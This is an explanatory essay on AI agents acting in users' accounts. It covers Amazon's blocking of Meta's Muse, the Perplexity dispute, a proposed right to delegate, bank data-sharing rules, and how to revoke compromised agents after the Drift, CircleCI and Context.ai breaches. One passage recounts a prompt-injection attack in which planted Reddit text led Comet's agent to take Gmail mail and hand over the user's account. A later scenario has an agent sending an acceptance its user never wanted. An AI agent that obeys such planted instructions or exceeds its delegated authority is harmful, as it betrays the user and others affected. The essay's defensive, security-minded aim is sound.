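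Amazon then relied on its terms of service and its own technical controls. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that Meta had declined its earlier request to remove Amazon from the assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the Conditions of Use customers had accepted. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

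If Amazon's block affects only Muse, it is an example of a service selectively revoking an agent's access. The block depends on Amazon recognising Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself. Comet got past Amazon's earlier blocks, and a later version of Muse might get past this one.

The day after the Muse block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that evidence from its own servers contradicted, and that both the block and the complaint rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The August ruling rested on the finding that Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's, so evidence that they do could reopen the question of access.

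### Why a service might refuse an agent

An agent in a customer's account can be dangerous even if she trusts it. Educated Guesswork describes an attack that Brave, a rival browser maker, demonstrated on Comet. The user asked the browser to summarise a Reddit page, and text planted there made the agent take email from her Gmail account and let the attacker into her Perplexity account. A malicious seller could hide similar instructions in a product photo on Amazon. A shopping agent has to look at product photos, so its maker can't simply block them.

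A hijacked agent can harm more people than the customer who connected it. It could order goods for a thief, which the service may have to refund, or post fake reviews that mislead other shoppers. The service can also see an attack spreading across thousands of accounts, while each customer sees only her own. The 2021 survey of Google users found that people forget what they have connected, so a service that had to wait for every customer to revoke a compromised agent would wait a long time.

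Amazon also says that it should be free to choose its business partners. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon added that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords and that anything they share goes into secure storage.

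Security is a stronger reason to block an agent that is under attack than to ban it permanently. Educated Guesswork points out that ordinary browsers have serious flaws too, and doubts that security alone explains Amazon's lawsuit. The appeals judges thought Amazon's evidence of cyber-risk was limited. They also gave little weight to Amazon's complaint that the assistant made shopping worse, since customers who chose the assistant would blame the assistant.

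### Why a user might insist on one

Maya is allowed to compare prices, read reviews and place an order by hand. If she has software do the same things on her own computer, it is hard to see why the shop should decide which software she uses. People already use browsers that block advertisements, translate pages or read them aloud, whether or not the site's owner approves. Educated Guesswork cites a design principle from the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards: users' needs come first when interests conflict.

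A shop's interests can conflict with its customer's. A service that can exclude any agent can also exclude those that compete with it. Many Amazon searches show products whose sellers have paid for a high position, but an agent can skip those and rank the rest by what its user wants. SiliconANGLE suggests that lost advertising could be the real reason for Amazon's objections, and notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant.

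Others worry that a broad hacking law could harm research. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, a lawyer for the institute, which supported Perplexity in court, calls the ruling a win for user control and for independent journalism and research.

Perplexity compared its assistant to Safari filling in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity had described the assistant as acting like an efficient human shopper. Amazon's argument is stronger, because a browser filling in an address doesn't choose what to buy. But a human helper would also choose what to buy, and the user's case doesn't depend on the agent being passive.

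It also doesn't depend on the agent being disguised. Maya could want the shop to know that an agent is acting for her, partly so that she can revoke its access later. Perplexity's reason for withholding the label makes sense only as long as the shop may refuse every agent that shows one. A rule could require agents to identify themselves while limiting the reasons a service may refuse them.

### The argument for a right to delegate

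*Delegation Rights* proposes roughly that kind of rule. It addresses who should decide whether a person must use her account by hand or may have an agent use it for her. The proposed right has four limits: the user can revoke it, she remains the account holder, the agent can do only what she could do herself, and the right covers only how the account is used, without granting new access to the platform's systems.

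The case for revocability goes like this:

1. The agent has no claim of its own on the service. Its authority comes from the account holder.
2. The account holder keeps the account while the agent acts for her.
3. If she couldn't withdraw the agent's authority, the arrangement would start to resemble giving the account away.
4. She must therefore be able to end the agent's authority and keep the account.

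The paper also makes an economic argument. If a platform can ban agents at any time, users and agent makers will hesitate to invest in making agents work well there, because the platform can wait until they have spent the money and then demand a share. The paper models this as bargaining among the user, the agent's maker and the platform. Each receives its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the total across every order in which the three could join.

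Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose shopping with an agent is worth 12 in total to the user, the platform and the agent's maker, and shopping by hand is worth 6 in total to the user and the platform. If the platform can refuse the agent, the user and the agent's maker together can get nothing without the platform's consent. If the law protects the agent's access, those two can still get 6 together when talks with the platform fail. Every other combination of the parties is worth nothing.

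| Who decides | User's share | Maker's share | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| User | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The total is 12 either way. The platform gains 2 from being able to refuse, even if it never does, and the agent's maker has less reason to improve its product. But the paper doesn't conclude that users should always decide, because an agent's maker doesn't bear all the harm its product may do to the platform and to other people, and so will spend too little on safety. The paper therefore favours certified delegation, in which a platform must admit agents that meet standards for matters such as authorisation, security and revocability, and may refuse the rest. Its simulations illustrate how this could work but don't estimate the effects in any real dispute.

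The first premise of the case for revocability holds for Maya's own mail account. It is weaker for a work account, where her authority comes from her employer, and for anything involving other people's information. The paper gives the example of WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and an agent called Doubao. An agent that reads one person's chats also reads her friends' messages, though they haven't approved it.

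The second premise is true as a matter of contract, but a legal right to revoke an agent's access won't create the separate record needed to do it. Somebody would have to require services to keep that record or require agents to identify themselves.

A broader assumption is that a person who may do something by hand may also use a machine to do it. According to the paper, ordinary terms of use usually leave this open, but Amazon's require agents to identify themselves. Amazon can therefore argue that its customers never had the privilege they are supposedly delegating. The paper can still argue that the law shouldn't enforce such terms against safe agents, but it must rely on its economic arguments, because customers' existing rights don't settle the question.

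The paper also accepts limits on the rate of requests, since a shop that tolerates a person checking twenty prices may reasonably object to a program checking twenty thousand.

These objections count more against the right to delegate than against the conclusion about revocation. Someone who thinks Amazon is entitled to ban every agent can still agree that, when a service allows one, the customer should be able to remove it and keep her account.

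### How banks separated the customer from the app

This dispute arose in banking years before AI agents. Budgeting apps asked customers for their online banking passwords, logged in as them and copied the figures off the page. This caused the usual problems of sharing a password.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in January 2018 and which the UK also put into its law, limits when a bank can refuse to let a firm read a customer's payment account. The firm needs authorisation or registration from a regulator and the customer's explicit consent, and it must identify itself to the bank each time it connects. In return, the bank can't require a contract with the firm. It can refuse access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it normally has to tell the customer and report the refusal to the regulator.

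This is close to certified delegation. It resolves the dispute about labels by requiring the firm to identify itself and largely preventing the bank from using that information against the firm. The EU's technical rules let a firm use the customer login page in some circumstances if the bank's programming interface fails, but the firm must still be identifiable.

In the UK, the competition regulator ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to build a common interface. The customer approves each app separately on her own bank's login page instead of sharing her password. UK guidelines call for letting her withdraw access either in the app or at the bank. If she does it at the bank, she may still have to ask the app's maker to delete the data it has already copied.

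The US rule came later. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law from 2010, gives people a right to their financial data, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules under it in October 2024. They differ from the UK's in several ways:

| | UK | US rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may connect | Firms that a regulator has authorised or registered | Firms that certify to the customer that they will follow the rule |
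| Where the customer revokes | In the app or at the bank | In the app, as easily as she gave permission; the bank may offer a switch too |
| How long permission lasts | The firm must ask her to reconfirm every 90 days | At most a year before she must approve it again |
| What revocation requires | Access stops; data protection law governs copies | The firm stops collecting, tells the bank and others it shared data with, and generally stops using and keeping the data |
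| When the bank may refuse | Documented concerns about unauthorised or fraudulent access | Reasonable risk-management concerns, applied consistently |

As written, the US rule covers what happens after revocation in more detail. If Maya's travel agent had passed her mail to a hotel agent, a similar duty would help her by requiring the travel agent's operator to notify the hotel agent's operator when she withdrew her permission.

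The US rule, however, has had much less legal force. Banks sued the day the bureau issued it. In 2025 the bureau first told the court that the rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 version until the bureau had finished reconsidering it.

People adopted data sharing under both systems. The UK had more than 15 million active users of open banking by July 2025. The US bureau estimated that at least 100 million Americans had authorised a firm to use their financial data before any rule required banks to cooperate. The figures aren't comparable, because the UK figure counts active users of the regulated interface, while the American estimate includes people who had handed over their passwords. Still, many American banks and data firms had moved to separate tokens by agreement. Customers can get a way to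 cut off each app's access without a law requiring it, if both companies find it worthwhile.

A law has more effect on who may refuse access. The 2024 US rule would have banned fees for the required access. In July 2025, with the rule in doubt, JPMorgan Chase told data firms that it would start charging them, long after they had built businesses on its customers' data. By November it had reached agreements with the largest of them. *Delegation Rights* predicts this kind of bargaining when a platform controls access. An American bank customer may be able to disconnect one budgeting app and keep the rest, but whether the app can connect at all depends largely on terms that two companies negotiated and she has never seen.

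## Containing a compromised or misbehaving agent

Once someone who is entitled to remove an agent decides to do it, what they need to revoke depends on what went wrong. Maya knows only that the hotel received a message accepting an offer she didn't want. There are four possible causes:

- Someone stole the travel agent's credential and wrote to the hotel without using the agent.
- A message in Maya's inbox contained planted instructions, and the agent followed them. This is prompt injection.
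- The agent misjudged the offer, with no outsider involved.
- Someone stole Maya's own login and wrote to the hotel as her.

An attacker doesn't need to steal a credential to carry out a prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues describe it as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority, and point out that an inbox is both something an agent acts on and a source of such content. Revoking the access of an agent that books travel therefore doesn't remove the danger, because the planted message is still in the inbox and another agent that sorts the mail may read it next.

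| What went wrong | What to revoke if the agent has its own grant | What to revoke if it shares Maya's session | Whether Maya is locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the agent's credential | The grant and all its tokens | The session, and the password if the agent had it | Not with a grant; with a shared session, until she logs in again |
| Prompt injection | The grant, at least until she has removed the planted message | The agent's control of the browser, and the session if the agent may have passed on the cookie | Not with a grant; with a shared session, only if it has to end |
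| The agent's own mistake | The grant | The agent's control of the browser, and the session if the agent runs elsewhere on a copied cookie | Not with a grant; with a shared session, only if it has to end |
| Theft of Maya's login | Every session, every grant and the password | The same | Yes, until she proves who she is |

If the agent has its own grant, Maya can revoke it before she knows the cause. If she was wrong about the agent, she loses only the time it takes to reconnect it. But revoking the grant won't stop a thief who has her login.

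### When the owner should be locked out

In August 2026 Anthropic began locking people out of their Claude accounts because malware had copied their login sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*. The malware also took saved passwords and credentials for other programs. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) adds that the thieves consumed victims' paid usage, and that Anthropic removed payment methods and refunded those affected. Locking out the owners was reasonable here because a thief with a copied cookie looks like the owner to the service.

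If a thief has Maya's login, all her grants must be revoked along with her sessions, because the thief may have connected his own program. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes criminals who telephoned employees, posed as IT support and talked them into approving a malicious program. Salesforce itself issued the program's tokens, and the approval let the criminals get around password resets. Maya might not be able to tell a thief's program from one she had forgotten, so it is safer to remove every connected program and reconnect the ones she wants.

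Parecki's Global Token Revocation draft is a tool for containing a compromised or misbehaving agent. It revokes a user's tokens and makes her log in again. The sender of the request identifies the user, for instance by email address. The server must revoke her refresh tokens but may leave her access tokens to expire. Its success code means only that revocation has started, so a security team that needs to know when it has finished must arrange a separate notification.

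Parecki submitted the draft as an individual, so it has no formal standing at the IETF, but companies already use it. Okta, which sells login systems to businesses, has a feature called Universal Logout that can be started manually by an administrator or automatically by a risk policy. According to Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for supported apps*, a customer's own apps must support the request defined in the draft before the feature can log people out of them.

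This request identifies the user and has no field for an agent, so using it when only one agent is at fault can disrupt the user and her other agents. Suppose Maya's employer runs her mailbox, and its security software detects the travel agent writing to hotels at three in the morning. If the software sends a revocation request for Maya, she has to log in again on her laptop and phone, and the sorting agent stops once its current access token expires.

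Auth0, another login provider, has built a version of Parecki's draft in which the request revokes session cookies and refresh tokens but not access tokens. Maya could therefore lose her session while the travel agent kept working until its access token expired.

The request can also fail to cut off a stolen login immediately. According to Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout*, Universal Logout revokes only the refresh tokens for Microsoft 365 and several other Microsoft products. A thief who is already logged in could stay logged in until the access tokens expire.

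Parecki also warns that anyone able to send these requests could log people out on purpose. The draft recommends giving the sender a credential that works only for these requests and only for the sender's own users.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

The best-documented theft of an agent's tokens happened in August 2025 and involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection had its own credential, usually an OAuth token.

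According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025. The attackers first got into Salesloft's GitHub account, then reached Drift's cloud servers and took customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce. SC Media reports that more than 700 organisations were affected.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. The FBI says this ended the attackers' access through the app, 12 days after its first known misuse. Customers' employees could still log in to Salesforce. They lost only the link with Drift, which an administrator could restore in a few clicks.

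That first notice was less helpful as a warning, because it asked customers to reconnect Drift without telling them that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer who followed it would have got the chat agent working again without knowing to look for missing data.

It also covered only Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that Google confirmed on 28 August that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email. The attackers had used these tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked the tokens. Within each company, the attackers could reach only the accounts connected to Drift. Customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves.

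Later measures went much further than the stolen tokens:

| Measure | Dates in 2025 | What customers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking Drift's Salesforce tokens | 20 August | The connection, until an administrator approved it again |
| Disabling every Salesloft integration with Salesforce | 28 August to 7 September | Syncing, forecasts and automated work that relied on Salesforce data |
| Taking Drift offline | 5 to 16 September | The chat agent on their websites |

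Salesforce disabled the other integrations as a precaution, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity in them. Salesloft told customers in *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) that they would need help reconciling their data before syncing could resume. Ten days without syncing is a serious disruption when the integrations were probably sound, but neither company could be sure of that on 28 August.

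The Drift case is good evidence that separate tokens let a company cut off one agent for hundreds of customers without locking out their employees. It also shows that a separate token doesn't make an agent safe, because Salesloft held so many customers' tokens that one break-in exposed them all. We can learn little from the case about agents that misbehave, since the chat agent did nothing wrong. The thieves went straight to Salesforce, so switching off the agent would not have stopped them.

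### A stolen cookie at CircleCI

CircleCI builds and tests its customers' software, so it stores many of their passwords and keys. On 16 December 2022, malware infected an engineer's laptop and stole the cookie for a single sign-on session, which is one login for several company systems. CircleCI (2023) reported that the engineer had logged in with a second factor and that the company's antivirus software missed the malware. The cookie let the thief impersonate the engineer from another location and reach some of the company's production systems.

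The response went far beyond one session. SecurityWeek reports that CircleCI learned of suspicious activity on 29 December and began replacing all its customers' GitHub tokens two days later. Replacing them took time, even though GitHub raised its request limits to help. On 4 January CircleCI told every customer to replace every secret they had stored with it, in an email reproduced in The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach*.

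The comparison doesn't show that a shared session causes a larger reset than a separate token. CircleCI could have ended the engineer's session without affecting anyone else, but it needed the wider reset because the thief had reached systems that held other people's secrets. The Drift theft also exposed other secrets, on a smaller scale. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure provider and Drift customer, searched the stolen text of its support cases, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all.

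No AI agent was involved at CircleCI, but a thief could do the same with a cookie that an agent holds.

### An agent's connected accounts in 2026

In June 2025 Context.ai released an office product with AI agents that could act in users' other applications. An employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" on the permission screen. Context.ai says in its *Security Update* (2026) that Vercel's settings appear to have let that choice grant broad permissions in its Google Workspace.

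Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware that infected Context.ai around February 2026. Context.ai found an intruder on its servers in March, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the servers and the product. It did not learn until 19 April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account and then the employee's Vercel account, and then read some customers' stored settings. Vercel doesn't explain how the attacker got from the AI tool's access to control of the whole Google account. Vercel finished its remediation on 16 October.

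The agent had its own grant, so Vercel could have revoked it without locking the employee out. But the attacker used the agent's stolen token to take over the employee's login, and after that, revoking only the agent's grant would have left the attacker in the employee's account. The "Allow All" choice probably made matters worse, though Vercel's description of the incident doesn't show how much a narrower grant would have prevented.

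Context.ai doesn't list revoking users' tokens among the steps it took in March. Closing the servers stopped its own agents but couldn't cancel any tokens that someone had already copied. A company that shuts down an agent product no longer needs its users' tokens, so it should revoke them all whether or not it suspects a theft.

### Whether detection is the real bottleneck

These incidents suggest an objection to spending much effort on revocation, which is that most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem.

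| Incident | Start | First sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's Salesforce tokens | First known use, 8 August 2025 | 20 August | Revoked the same day |
| Drift Email tokens | Known use, 9 August 2025 | Confirmed 28 August | Google revoked them and announced it that day |
| CircleCI | Laptop infected, 16 December 2022 | 29 December | Token replacement from 31 December; all customers told on 4 January |
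| Context.ai | About February 2026 | Intruder found in March; token theft recognised on 19 April | Servers closed in March; affected customers told in April |

For thefts like these, the objection is largely right. According to Cloudflare's logs, the attackers entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in three minutes and 22 seconds. Even a token that expired after five minutes might not have interrupted that export. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August. Cloudflare saw no activity by the attackers after 17 August, so the revocation may have prevented nothing there.

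Finding a problem didn't always lead immediately to all the necessary revocations. Eight days passed between the first Drift revocation and the Drift Email revocation, although the same company held both sets of tokens. People had to work out which other credentials the thief could have reached.

Separate credentials also make detection easier. Salesloft could publish the IP addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from, and it told its partners to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Such a list wouldn't be possible for a session Maya shares with an agent, because she uses it at home, at work and in hotels.

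They also make it easier to act on a suspicion. Salesloft revoked the connections on the day it detected a problem, apparently before it knew how much the attackers had taken. It might have hesitated if revoking them had locked thousands of people out of Salesforce.

The objection is weaker when the agent itself misbehaves. A careful thief hides the evidence, as the Drift attackers did when they deleted the record of their export job, but the travel agent's reply to the hotel is in Maya's sent folder. Once she reads it, any further delay in stopping the agent comes from revocation. If nobody notices the reply, expiry dates and narrow scopes still limit the damage.

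### When a stranger finds the token

Sometimes an outsider notices a leaked credential before its owner does, for instance in a public code repository. GitHub lets anyone who finds a GitHub token revoke it. In March 2026 it extended this from personal access tokens, which people create for their own scripts, to tokens that belong to connected programs (GitHub, 2026). Anyone who finds an agent's token for someone's GitHub account can now revoke it.

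The finder needs no GitHub account and no connection with the owner. Sending the token is enough, and it works like this:

1. The finder submits up to 1,000 tokens in a request, with a limit of 60 requests an hour.
2. GitHub revokes each valid token and immediately removes any access it gave to an organisation.
3. GitHub records the revocation in the owner's security log and emails the owner.
4. The owner creates a new credential if she still wants the program to work. GitHub can't reactivate the old one.

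Anyone who has the token can already use it for everything it permits, so the added risk of letting strangers revoke it is that someone stops an agent in the middle of useful work. That risk seems worth taking to close a public leak quickly, and the owner's login keeps working.

The arrangement depends on the agent having its own token. GitHub's list doesn't include session cookies or passwords, and a stranger who could revoke Maya's cookie would log her out too. The arrangement also doesn't help when a thief keeps a stolen token private. The finder may have only one of several tokens, so the owner should still revoke the program's whole grant when the email arrives.

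### What Maya should do

Maya should first take a quick look for signs that someone has her own login, such as a session she doesn't recognise, changed recovery details, an app she never approved or malware on her computer. If she finds any, she should follow the last row of the table below. Otherwise she should take screenshots of the odd messages, her session list and her connected apps, since some of this may disappear when she revokes access. Then she cuts off the agent:

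| How the travel agent gets in | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| Its own grant | Remove it on the mail provider's page of connected apps. End any session it also has. If the sorting agent shares the same entry, reconnect that agent afterwards. |
| Built into her browser | Turn off the feature or remove the extension. If the agent may have copied the cookie, log out and back in. If it could read her password, change it. |
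| Remote browser with copied cookies | Uninstall whatever copied them. Log in from a different browser. End the old session from there. |
| Separate profile where she logged in | Log out inside the profile, or end its session from the provider's list. Delete the profile and any password it saved. |
| Stored password | Withdraw its permission to use her password manager. Change the password. End its session. |
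| A second account | End the sharing. |
| A credential broker | Revoke the agent's handle. If the broker itself may have leaked the password, change it and end all sessions. |
| Someone has Maya's own login | Move to a device she trusts. Correct the recovery details. Change the password. End every session and revoke every grant. Do the same for other accounts whose passwords the thief may have. |

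If the travel agent followed planted instructions, she should also delete the message that contained them before the sorting agent reads it. Whatever the cause, she needs to remove forwarding rules, extra passwords and anything else the travel agent left in the account.

She can then check that the agent is out:

1. She waits until the last access token should have expired, which usually takes about an hour.
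2. She reloads the lists of sessions and connected apps and looks for the travel agent in both.
3. She sends herself a message with an unusual subject line and asks the travel agent for the subject of her newest email. A correct answer means that it still has access. A wrong answer or a refusal is weaker evidence, because someone else may have a copy of its credential.
4. She looks through her sent folder and the provider's activity log, if it has one, for anything dated after the revocation that neither she nor the sorting agent did.
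5. She repeats the second and fourth checks a few days later, in case a scheduled task has started the agent again.

If new activity appears after the user revokes the agent's credentials, she has either missed one or misjudged the cause. Because revoking only the agent's access didn't stop the activity, she should assume that someone has her login and accept being locked out for a while.
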